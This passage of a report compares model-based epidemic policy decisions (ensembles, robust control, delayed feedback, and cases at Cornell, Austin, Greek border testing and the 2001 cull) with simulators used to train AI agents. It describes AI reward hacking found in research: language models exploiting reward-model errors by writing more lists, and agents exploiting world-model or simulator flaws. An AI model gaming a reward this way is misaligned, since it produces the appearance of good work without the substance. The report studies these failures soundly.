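A search magnifies any shared error that remains after the models are averaged. In the earlier example of 1,000 lockdown schedules, all with a true peak of 20%, the best-looking schedule had a predicted peak of about 13.5%. If the ministry scores each schedule with the average of ten models whose errors are independent, the best-looking schedule has a predicted peak of about 18%. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that prediction is 15.2%, and even with an unlimited number of models it rises only to 15.4%.

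### Asking models to rank policies

Howerton and colleagues point out that officials deciding on a measure need to know the difference between the scenarios with and without it. Their evaluation didn't test that difference, which would be hard to do because only one of the scenarios can come true.

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams with 17 models to compare four policies for a typical American county of 100,000 people in May 2020. The policies differed in when nonessential workplaces would reopen. These are the combined results, with each team given equal weight:

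| Policy | Fall in median infections, compared with reopening at once | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |

The models gave very different numbers of infections but generally ranked the policies in the same order. This agreement is only somewhat encouraging, because the policies differ mainly in how long people stay apart, and nearly any model of a contagious disease will show fewer infections when people stay apart for longer. The order reverses if the goal is to keep workplaces open. A county therefore has to decide whether preventing nearly 8,000 infections justifies 55 more days of closure, and to do that it needs the infection numbers, on which the models disagreed.

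Some of the disagreement came from wording rather than epidemiology. In the first round, teams interpreted "days closed" in different ways, and after a discussion their figures for the simplest policies matched. Shea and colleagues kept the results anonymous during the discussion so that teams would not simply defer to a famous group.

They later compared the projections with 84 real counties that had kept restrictions in place. The median county reported 48 deaths, and the ensemble's median was 73, with a middle range of 12 to 228. That is a fair result for a projection made so early. But the comparison covers only the policy of staying closed, so it can't show whether the ranking was right.

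### The average, the worst case and the penalty

When models disagree about which policy is best, someone must choose how to combine them. In the earlier example, the choice was between isolating people with symptoms and having everyone distance, and half of all transmission happened before symptoms appeared. Suppose a ministry has four models, and only one includes transmission before symptoms.

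| Policy | Peak in the three models without it | Peak in the model with it | Average | Worst case | Average plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distancing | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Isolation | 6.3% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 15.3% |

A ministry that minimizes the average across the four models picks isolation and gets a peak of 19.5%. The correct model would need about 42% of the weight to change that choice. Its past forecasts might not justify giving it more weight, because all four models can fit the same cases equally well before anyone starts isolating. Once the policy is in force, their predictions diverge and the ministry can adjust the weights. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* describes a similar approach for influenza scenarios, which identified the most likely ones early in the season in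 a retrospective test.

Minimizing the worst case leads to distancing, because one dissenting model is enough to change the decision. The weakness of this rule is that a bad model can also change it. If someone added a fifth model in which hardly anybody complies with distancing and the peak is 28%, the ministry would go back to isolation.

Penalizing disagreement, as in the last column, also leads to choosing distancing. But the standard deviation includes results that are better than average as well as those that are worse. With a penalty of two standard deviations, a policy with a peak of 1% in half the models and 11% in the other half would score 16% and be ranked below distancing, even though its peak is lower than distancing's in every model.

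Robust control, which economists borrowed from engineering, lies between the average and the worst case. It shifts probability towards the models in which a policy does badly, and a constant θ limits the shift. For a cost such as the peak, the score is

θ × ln(average of e^(peak/θ))

A very large θ gives the ordinary average, and a very small one gives the worst case. With θ at 5 percentage points, the weight on the dissenting model when scoring isolation rises from 25% to 82%. Isolation then scores about 13.6%, and distancing scores better. The mathematics does not determine which θ the ministry should use.

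The economists Michael Barnett, Greg Buchak and Constantine Yannelis applied robust control to COVID-19 in 2020, with uncertainty about R0 and the death rate. Allowing for error brought restrictions close to what full knowledge would have justified when the planner's initial estimates understated the disease's severity, but changed little when they overstated it. This asymmetry is useful, but the result covers wrong parameter values, not a process missing from the model.

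### The same rules in machine learning

AI researchers met this problem when they began training agents in world models. A common precaution is to train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and diverge elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign that the agent has wandered into unfamiliar territory. The agent then trains on a reduced reward:

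adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Two methods from 2020 popularized penalizing an agent when its models are uncertain or disagree. MOPO subtracts a penalty based on the largest uncertainty that any of the networks assigns to its own prediction. MOReL ends the simulated run with a large penalty once the networks disagree by more than a set amount. The MOPO paper proves that the penalized score won't overstate the agent's real performance, provided the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's true error everywhere. In practice, nobody can check that condition where there are no data.

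Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier dosing example, an analyst fitted a straight line to a benefit that collapses at the maximum dose. If the analyst fits a hundred straight lines to different samples of the data, they will all slope upward and favor the maximum dose. With enough data the lines become practically identical, so the penalty for disagreement disappears where the error is largest. Disagreement among models shows where data are scarce, but it can miss an error in the form the models share. That limit would also apply to an ensemble of the world models used in *EpiWorld* (2026), where a language model proposes epidemic policies.

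Domain randomization trains a single policy across many versions of a simulator, each with different values for the uncertain parameters. OpenAI used it in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block, entirely in simulation. On the real robot, the policy typically managed 13 turns in a row, while one trained without randomization typically managed none. In simulation, the first policy usually reached 50, the most the test allowed, so a large gap between simulated and real performance remained.

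In an epidemic simulator, a designer could draw the infectious period at random, or include transmission before symptoms in one run out of four. An agent that had to choose either isolation or distancing for the whole run would still choose isolation, because it maximizes its average reward. But an agent that remembers past observations can learn to start with isolation and switch to distancing if infections keep rising. This policy is better than either fixed choice if the switch comes early enough. The agent can learn it only if some of the simulated epidemics include transmission before symptoms.

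Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well without being better. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent this with an ensemble of several reward models. They scored each answer by its lowest rating, or by its average rating with a penalty for disagreement among the models. When they used these scores to pick the best of many answers, the problem practically disappeared. However, they used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, so the experiment mostly tested for errors that come from limited data and random starting points, which ensembles catch best.

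Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion the same year, that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles did better when their members differed from the earliest stage of training, which the formula predicts if those differences lower ρ. But some errors remained in every ensemble. For example, the reward models all overrated answers written as lists, so the trained model wrote more and more lists.

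The more recent method of Liu, Sun and Zheng, described earlier, covers far more possibilities than a handful of trained reward models, because it accounts for every reward with a given correlation to the proxy.

### When every model agrees

Suppose now that all four of the ministry's models leave out transmission before symptoms. Each predicts a peak of 6.3% with isolation and 11.8% with distancing. Because the models agree, the average, the worst case, the penalized score and robust control all give these same two numbers, and all favor isolation. The true peak with isolation is 19.5%, about three times what all four models predict.

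When several models agree that a policy is good, their agreement is weaker evidence if a search found the policy than if someone proposed it before seeing the scores. Among thousands of policies, some look good because of one model's mistake and others because of a mistake that all the models share. Penalizing disagreement between the models screens out the first kind but leaves the second near the top of the list.

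Adding more models of the same kind won't help, but adding one with a different structure might, even if it forecasts no better than the rest. A ministry could identify an assumption that the winning policy relies on and add a model in which that assumption is false. If the policy lets infections rise to the hospital limit, the added model could have immunity fade, and if the policy relies on testing and isolation, the model could have some people ignore a positive result. The ministry would then search for the best policy again and repeat the process.

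Noticing what a model leaves out takes more imagination than computing power. If the same people had built a dozen more versions of the University of Illinois campus model, those versions would probably also have left out the students who broke the rules.

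## Decisions that were corrected by real data

Measurements of a real epidemic can reveal an error that nobody thought to look for in the model. Suppose the ministry in the running case wants to hold infections at 0.1% of the population. It believes R0 is 3, so it permanently cuts transmission by two-thirds. If R0 is really 3.3, each case infects 1.1 others, and infections double in a little over three months. But if the ministry tightens the rules whenever infections rise above 0.1% and loosens them whenever they fall below, infections stay close to 0.1% with either value of R0, and the ministry doesn't have to find out which is right. This also works if people tire of the restrictions and the ministry's model leaves that out.

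Engineers call this feedback control. It works only if the strictest available measure can make infections fall and the data arrive soon enough.

### Acting on old data

Suppose the ministry's only measure is a lockdown that cuts transmission by 80%. It locks down when reported infections pass 0.1% of the population and reopens when they drop below that level. In the running example, infections grow at 0.143 a day while the country is open and fall at about 0.029 a day during lockdown. If the reports are 14 days old, infections have already reached 0.73% when the lockdown begins. They then take 68 days to fall back to 0.1%, and the ministry learns of this 14 days later.

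| Age of the reports | Peak infectious share | Length of first lockdown | Days open before the next | Average infectious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 0.1% | Very short | Very few | 0.1% |
| 7 days | 0.27% | 42 days | 8 | 0.16% |
| 14 days | 0.73% | 82 days | 17 | 0.28% |
| 21 days | 1.9% | 117 days | 26 | 0.5% |

In every row, the country spends about five-sixths of its time in lockdown, because undoing one day of growth takes five days of lockdown. With reports 14 days old, the ministry therefore imposes as much lockdown as it would with current data, but the country has nearly three times as many infections.

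Under-reporting does less harm if it is steady. When reports always miss the same share of infections, the ministry keeps infections higher than it intended, but they don't swing up and down.

*Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations that include chance. To hold infections near a target, its algorithm chooses every week between no restrictions, distancing that halves transmission, and a lockdown that cuts it by 80%. The algorithm estimates the current reproduction number from recent cases, simulates each option about 12 days ahead, and picks the one with the lowest expected total penalty for infections and restrictions. When Beregi and Parag added a delay or under-reporting, the algorithm used each measure for about the same share of days as before, but at the wrong times.

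They then combined an average reporting delay of 10.5 days with a reporting rate of about 30%, both based on COVID-19 data from Italy and France. The next table shows roughly how far infections overshot the target.

| Simulated disease | Rules reviewed weekly | Rules reviewed every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (6.5 days from one infection to the next) | 5 times the target | 10 times |
| Ebola (15 days) | 3 times | 4 times |

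Ebola spreads more slowly, so a late decision does less harm. Beregi and Parag also found that a reporting delay does more harm when it is nearly the same for every case. If delays vary, some reports arrive early and give the algorithm some information about what is happening now.

A fixed cycle of 45 days of lockdown and nine days without restrictions, which ignores the data, kept peaks lower than the algorithm did once the average delay reached about 10.5 to 14 days, depending on how much the delay varied. But designing such a cycle requires knowing in advance how fast the disease spreads and how well lockdown works, and the cycle can't adjust if these change. When a simulated new variant raised R0 from 3.5 to 4.5, the algorithm adjusted and kept infections near the target.

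The test behind these results was favorable in one respect, because the algorithm made its projections with the same kind of model that generated the "real" epidemic. Beregi and Parag varied how well the restrictions worked, and the algorithm still coped, though with larger swings. But they left out people's own responses to the epidemic. The test was also harsh in one respect, because the algorithm didn't correct for delays or missing cases, whereas health agencies often try to.

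A simpler precaution is to assume that the epidemic is worse than it looks. *Control of SIR Epidemics* (She, Xin and colleagues, 2024) derives a policy that assumes the epidemic is as large as the measurement error allows. The policy keeps infections below a chosen limit, but uses more isolation than it would with perfect information. In the running case with 14-day-old reports, the ministry would have to lock down when reported infections are about a seventh of the level it wants to stay below.

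### Cornell tests its students

In June 2020, Peter Frazier and colleagues at Cornell University were assessing whether students could safely return to its campus in Ithaca, New York. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes the SEIR model they built, which had separate groups for students and employees. In the model, people who tested positive went into isolation and their contacts went into quarantine. The team chose a plausible range for every parameter based on what researchers knew at the time. The parameters that mattered most were R0, test sensitivity, the chance that an infected person develops symptoms, and two contact-tracing parameters. For several parameters, varying that parameter alone across its range changed the predicted number of infections by more than 500, compared with a baseline of about 250.

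The team asked how much testing would keep an outbreak small under most of the plausible parameter values, because a single forecast would not have been useful. It ranked sets of values by how pessimistic they were, up to a set with only about a 1% chance that reality would be worse. In the model, testing twice a week kept infections below 1,000 in all but the most pessimistic sets, and more frequent testing kept outbreaks manageable even in those. The university decided that if it reopened, it would test as often as it reliably could.

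Cornell used the same reasoning to choose a shallow nasal swab over a deep one. A deep swab detects more infections, but it is unpleasant, and students might avoid it. Cornell could measure the shallow swab's lower sensitivity before term, but it could not know how many students would avoid the deep swab until the program was running.

The team also simulated a rule that would close the campus if confirmed cases passed a set number within a few weeks. As the assumptions became more pessimistic, infections rose rapidly without the rule, but with it they rose and then fell, because faster outbreaks triggered the closure sooner.

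Frazier's team then compared reopening with teaching online. Many students had already signed leases in Ithaca and said they would come anyway, and the university would have had little power to make them take tests. The team drew 200 sets of parameters at random, and online teaching led to more infections than reopening in nearly all of them. This result depends on how many students would have skipped voluntary tests. When the team repeated the calculation with autumn data, it found that online teaching would have kept infections as low as reopening only if more than 80% of the returning students had kept taking tests all semester.

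About three-quarters of the students came back. Fewer than 250 people were infected in the autumn, and fewer than 1,044 students and employees over the whole academic year. The autumn total was close to the middle scenario from Frazier's team, but the team calls the match accidental because the inputs had been so uncertain.

Test results also exposed mistakes in the plan. Contact tracing revealed that athletes and members of fraternities and sororities spread the virus much more than other students, which the team hadn't known. In the spring, Cornell began testing them three times a week. The following August, with the Delta variant spreading, the university planned to test vaccinated students once a week. Cases grew quickly at the start of term, so it tested the most social students more often and cut the delay between a positive test and isolation from two days to one. Daily cases then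 fell sharply. This is better evidence for the value of feedback than the good first year, because the model-based plan was too weak and Cornell learned this from the data in time to correct it.

Cornell had advantages besides its model. Its veterinary college could process tests on a large scale, Ithaca had little infection and is hours from any big city, the university had a hotel for isolating people, and students were mostly willing to follow the rules. The University of Illinois planned to test just as often, but its plan ran into trouble because some students who tested positive went to parties. Notre Dame, Michigan State and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill switched to remote operations within weeks of reopening, according to *Simulation-based what-if analysis for controlling the spread of Covid-19 in universities*. Cornell's model probably helped most by persuading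 the university to build so much testing capacity, which then protected the campus even where the model was wrong.

### Austin's hospital triggers

Austin, Texas, based its restrictions on daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. Case counts depend on how many people get tested, and deaths come weeks after infection. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response* notes that admissions were a better guide to how full the hospitals would be a week or two later.

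*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) used an SEIR simulator to search for the best trigger for lockdowns. The plan alternated between a lockdown that cut transmission by 90% and a relaxed state that cut it by 40%. The search minimized the days of lockdown while keeping patients within hospital capacity. The resulting trigger was an average of 80 admissions a day through the end of September 2020 and 215 a day after that.

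The later trigger was probably so high because the simulated epidemic was running out of people to infect. By October 2021, 79% of the simulated population had caught the virus. *Disproportionate impacts of COVID-19 in a large US city* estimates that about 11% of people in Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had been infected by late September 2020, and 24% by June 2021. A city that followed the original plan without checking would have raised its trigger to 215 while relying on immunity it didn't have.

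The plan also relied on shielding that cut transmission to vulnerable people by 95%. If shielding cut it by only 80%, the best triggers dropped to 30 and 110 admissions a day, and the expected time in lockdown rose from 135 days to 346. Duque and colleagues warned that their triggers would not work if shielding failed.

Austin had introduced an alert system based on this approach in May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe a version from that October with four stages: blue, yellow, orange and red. The search assumed that a day in each stage costs ten times as much as a day in the stage below. It then looked for the cheapest triggers with at least a 95% chance of keeping patients within the city's 331 intensive care beds. The team compared the result with rules based on two existing systems:

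| Rule | Trigger for red | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for Austin | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients | 39 | 38% |
| Based on a Harvard proposal | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

Yang and colleagues optimized the triggers on 300 simulated epidemics and scored them on 300 new ones, so the good result isn't due to lucky draws. But both sets came from the same simulator, with the same assumptions about transmission and hospital beds. The comparison therefore favors the optimized triggers, which were fitted to those assumptions.

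In October 2020 the hospitals lowered their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The team reran the search with the new estimate and got lower triggers for orange and red. The city delayed announcing the new triggers until admissions began to rise, to avoid undermining public trust, and then moved to red on December 23. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on January 12.

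The red stage lasted 48 days, far longer than the 14 in the table, although the table's figure assumed more beds and a higher trigger. A lockdown fixed at 14 days would have ended too soon. The red restrictions were also barely strict enough. The team estimated that each case under them would infect 1.02 others if everyone were susceptible. With a tenth of the population immune, that falls to about 0.9, so infections decline slowly. If people had complied a little less, even this strictest stage might not have reduced infections, and no choice of trigger could have fixed that.

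By March 22, 2021, Travis County had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole, 120 in Houston's county and 143 in Dallas's. These places differ in many ways besides their alert systems, so we can't credit the triggers with the whole gap, but the timing is consistent with the triggers having helped. In late September 2020, an estimated 11% of people in Travis County had been infected, compared with 7% statewide. By the following June, the estimates were 24% and 32%. That period included the winter wave, when Austin was using the revised triggers. Its residents may also have been more careful than other Texans that winter, even without the red alert.

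The case for the model is strongest for October. Hospitals reported a new bed count, and the city used the simulator to calculate new triggers quickly, while there was still time to prepare the public.

### Greece learns from its travelers

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with enough tests for about one in six arriving households. From August 6 to the end of October, it used an algorithm called Eva to choose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes how Eva worked.

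Eva used reinforcement learning but didn't train in a simulated epidemic, so it had no simulator to exploit. It grouped travelers by the country, and sometimes the region, they came from, and used roughly the last two weeks of test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. It gave most of the next day's tests to the groups with the highest estimates. It also tested some travelers from groups with little data, even if their estimated infection rates were fairly low, so that it would keep collecting data on those groups and could detect a sudden rise in infections.

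Test results took one or two days. An algorithm that did not account for this delay might keep testing an uncertain group when enough tests were already pending. Eva's calculations therefore included the information expected from pending tests.

In August and September, Eva caught an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as random testing would have. Greece never ran random testing alongside it for comparison. The estimate comes from a method called inverse propensity weighting, which counts each infected traveler more heavily the less likely Eva was to test them. Here is a made-up example:

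| Group | Travelers | Share tested | Infections found | Estimated infections in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 10 / 0.5 = 20 |
| Lower risk | 3,000 | 5% | 1 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 |

In the example, Eva used 650 tests and found 11 infections. The same number of tests, given at random to 4,000 travelers of whom 40 were infected, would find 6.5 on average, so Eva found 1.7 times as many. The method needs no model of the epidemic, only each traveler's chance of being tested. However, a few people in rarely tested groups can have a large effect on the estimate. One infected traveler in the example represents 20 infected travelers. For the real system, random testing would have found an estimated 54% as many infections as Eva, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

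In October, when there were fewer travelers and Greece could test a larger share of them, Eva's advantage over random testing shrank to a factor of 1.36. Eva also beat rules that chose travelers by their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, by 25% to 45% in the peak season and 9% to 14% in October. Used alone, those published figures were barely better than chance at identifying countries whose travelers had a high infection rate, and official case counts typically changed nine days after the infection rate among travelers did.

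People kept control of the more sensitive decisions. Eva's estimates helped the government decide which countries' travelers had to show a negative test before arriving, but officials made the final choice. Eva's designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that they chose methods whose reasoning officials could follow, partly so that epidemiologists could step in when they knew something the data didn't show.

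The algorithm itself accounts for more of the improvement here than in Austin or at Cornell, because the comparison holds the number of tests fixed. With random testing, Greece would have needed 85% more tests to catch as many infected travelers. But catching infections at the border was only a proxy for controlling the epidemic, and the figure doesn't measure how many infections this prevented in Greece. The country went back into lockdown at about the time Eva stopped, though this doesn't mean Eva failed, since the virus was also spreading inside the country.

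Eva's problem was also unusually suited to feedback. Its designers could count successes directly within two days, and a wasted test did little harm. A government deciding on a lockdown has to wait weeks for results, which are then mixed with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

### The foot-and-mouth cull

In 2001 Britain had an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. Modelers fitted their simulations to the outbreak as it unfolded. *Wrong, but Useful* reports that the modeling supported killing the animals on infected farms within 24 hours of diagnosis and the animals on all neighboring farms within 48 hours, whether or not those animals showed signs of disease.

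National culling policies began on March 27. By the end of the epidemic, 2,026 farms had been infected and the authorities had culled another 8,570 as a precaution, according to *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*. They culled about four farms as a precaution for every infected one, though not all of these neighbored an infected farm. *Parallels, differences and lessons* puts the number of animals killed to control the disease at 4.2 million.

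The veterinarian Paul Kitching and colleagues severely criticized the models in 2006, arguing that they rested on poor data and had never been properly validated. They also argued that the epidemic had peaked before the cull of neighboring farms could have had much effect, and that the traditional measures of banning animal movements and quickly slaughtering infected herds were already working.

David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told a parliamentary inquiry that this was "not just a computer model", because its incubation periods and other values came from the outbreak itself. The models' early predictions also closely matched the later course of the epidemic. But this match is weak evidence that the cull was necessary, because if the epidemic was about to decline anyway, a model in which the cull caused the decline could have fitted the case counts just as well.

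*The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) later found in simulations that culling neighboring farms reduced the number of farms that lost livestock. It concluded that the best national policy in 2001 would have been to cull all neighboring farms. Its measure is fair, since farms lose their animals to culls as well as to disease. But critics who distrust the original simulations have little reason to accept new ones that support the earlier results.

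There is also reason to doubt the models' guidance on individual farms. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that one of the main models reproduced the regional pattern of the disease well, but its simulations identified only about 12% of the farms that reported cases. Some of this error is unavoidable, because which farm the virus reaches next depends on chance. Even so, a model can be accurate enough to help officials decide where to send more vets without being accurate enough to choose which healthy herds to kill.

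The government had plenty of data in 2001, with new cases reported every day. But the effect of any measure took at least one incubation period to appear, and because the cull was national policy, there was no comparable region without it. Officials also couldn't simply wait for clearer evidence. *Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018) points out that waiting lets planners target their measures better, and that an outbreak may even die out by itself, but that the disease can spread in the meantime. Cornell could change its testing schedule and Austin could lower its triggers after seeing new data. Officials running a cull can use new data to spare the next farm, but they can't bring back the animals already killed, even if the model was wrong.

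## The same errors in simulated environments for AI agents

Officials fighting foot-and-mouth disease had one epidemic and could not restart it. AI developers can usually restart a simulated environment, and often a real one, as many times as they can afford. But their agents also search those environments much harder than any ministry has searched an epidemic model. Developers used four main kinds of simulator in 2025 and 2026:

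| Simulator | What produces the next state | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Equations of motion | Training a robot arm on a virtual table |
| Learned world model | A neural network trained on recordings | Training an agent to play a game |
| Language model in a role | A model that writes a customer's next message or a program's output | Testing a customer-service agent |
| Constructed task environment | Working software, with tasks and an automatic score | Training an agent to write code |

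*GEM* (2025), an open-source collection of constructed environments, includes language games, coding, mathematics and questions that the agent answers with a search engine. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such environments are more open-ended than older simulators, which fix the possible actions in advance. An agent in PandemicSimulator could only move up a stage, move down a stage or stay put, while a language-model agent can write any text and use any tool it has.

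### Robots in physics engines

*Physical AI* (2026) sorts the errors of robot simulators much as this report sorts those of epidemic models. It distinguishes wrong parameters, missing mechanisms, and faulty definitions of success. Under a faulty definition, a simulator might count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) measured how much such errors matter by building a simulated copy of a table with a low-cost robot arm. Five control systems then attempted the same 45 arrangements of household objects in the simulator and on the real arm. None of the systems had trained on data from the real setup.

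| Control system | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 doing the grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is a language model that controls the arm by writing code. The other four are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

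The simulator overestimated every system's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but it ranked the systems correctly. It overestimated GR00T by 18 points more than Galaxea, but Galaxea still ranked higher because its true lead was 29 points. The bottom of the ranking is less certain, because π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 on the real arm by a single success out of 45. Other simulators may rank systems less accurately. Hickok cites a study with 1,115 real trials in which the ranking from SIMPLER, an established robot simulator, agreed only weakly with the real one.

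Much of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robots knocked it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. This is a parameter error that weighing the bin would have revealed. The four neural networks had learned by imitating people who steered the simulated arm, so their training had not involved a search for flaws in the physics.

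Agents can also come to rely on such flaws. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites work from 2020 in which simulated robots took shortcuts through spaces that no real robot could cross. It also cites later work suggesting that less realistic simulators can produce navigation policies that work better in reality, perhaps because they give the policies less false detail to rely on.

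### Learned world models

A world model has an additional source of error, because a network has to learn the rules from recordings. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained an agent entirely inside a world model of a computer game and then tested it in the game itself. The agent controlled one of two five-hero teams that try to destroy each other's towers and base. The game favors one side, which wins every time the built-in opponent plays itself. Kieto's final agent won 70.2% of 600 games from the stronger side and none from the weaker one.

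The first versions won no games. The world model gave out too much experience, the points that make heroes stronger. Kieto then halved the reward for experience and adjusted some other rewards, which raised the win rate from 5.7% to 33.7%, the largest single improvement. A designer who knows the direction of a simulator's error can sometimes compensate for it by changing the reward.

Further training then cut the agent's wins from about 30 of 60 real games to between zero and eight within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the world model tracked this collapse. Simulated reward, simulated deaths and several others had correlations with real wins of at most 0.37 in absolute value. In the real games, kills and deaths fell almost in step with wins, because the agent was learning to avoid fights. Avoiding fights scored well because the reward penalized deaths and the world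 model gave too much reward for safe play.

The world model had passed the usual checks. On games like those in its training data, it predicted about the right number of fallen towers. On the agent's own games, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and its health predictions were less accurate than assuming no change.

World models for robots also tend to be too optimistic. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted one to a robot's surroundings using only successful attempts at moving a cup. They gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real robot. In 65 cases, the predicted outcome was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, because in a separate test with 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure, but human raters classed only eight as successes.

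*GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. The paper compared the world models with a physics simulator, so its results do not show how the policies would rank on a real robot.

Short predictions can limit the effect of a simulator's errors, as they probably did for the agent in *Dream-MPC*. Kieto's agent trained on simulated games of 1,400 steps, long enough for errors to build up.

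### Simulated customers

Developers often test customer-service agents on a simulated customer played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench, a widely used test with tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models as the customer, completing up to 77.8%.

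The simulated customers offered more information up front than real people did, stayed polite and seldom pushed back. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from the language model GPT-4o. More capable models did not reliably produce more realistic customers. Describing real customers' habits to the model made some of its habits more lifelike, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

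The automatic score, which checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state, was also doubtful. People judged 71% of the conversations scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. These judgments can be wrong too, since a satisfied customer may not know that the agent broke a company rule.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. They also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, grouped by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated attempts. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

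Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so scores on tasks chosen because agents scored zero will tend to rise in any second test. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, though that figure comes from only three tasks.

The agent also succeeded in 51% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English, compared with 39% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers were a less accurate guide to its results with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

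### Simulated software and constructed tasks

A language model can also simulate software by writing what a program would have returned. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading models on 400 cases and found that they were much less accurate when an action changed something than when it changed nothing. A model simulating a shop, for instance, has to keep track of the fact that an item is back in stock after its order is cancelled. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how the simulating model's responses drift away from those of any real system as an agent explores situations the model was not trained on.

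Agents can still learn well in an inaccurate simulator. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on office tasks, using either the real test software or a language model that imitated it. On harder tasks, the version trained with the imitation scored higher, with 64.7% against 60.8% on tasks with two applications and 34.5% against 28.6% on tasks with three. The real software returned fixed error messages, while the imitation explained mistakes, for example by pointing out that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break.

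The difference is small, since the percentages fit a test with 51 two-application tasks, in which case the imitation won by two tasks. But the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also reports larger gains from training with a simulator than from real environments alone. Its language model learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions and can imitate seven kinds of environment, including web browsers and phones. Developers can instruct it to create difficulties that are rare in reality, such as a search that returns only part of the answer.

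In a constructed task environment the software really runs, so most errors are in the score or the simulated people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) built more than 20,000 tasks around working databases and trained agents on them, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. On a later version of τ-bench, its larger agent's success rate rose from 40.7% to 79.5% after training. DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in that test, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning how that one model behaves.

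### When people adapt to the agent

Many epidemic models left out how people respond to an epidemic. A simulated environment for AI agents has the same flaw if it leaves out how customers, competitors or other agents change their behavior in response to the trained agent.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund claims a month for $50 each, and 20 are false. Checking every claim costs $2,000 and catches all the false ones. In a simulator built from the shop's records, an agent that skips the checks would score better, because paying 20 false claims costs only $1,000. But if customers learn that nobody checks and false claims rise to 100, the shop loses $5,000 a month. The agent's policy scored well only because the simulated customers never learned from it, which is the error described by the Lucas critique.

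Current studies neither confirm nor rule out this kind of adaptation. Zhou and colleagues found that people playing customers used more accusatory language than simulated customers did, but their word counts can't show whether the agent's mistakes provoked it. The participants played the role briefly and had no reason to learn the agent's habits. Kieto's opponent was a fixed program, so a rival that studied how the agent played might have beaten it.

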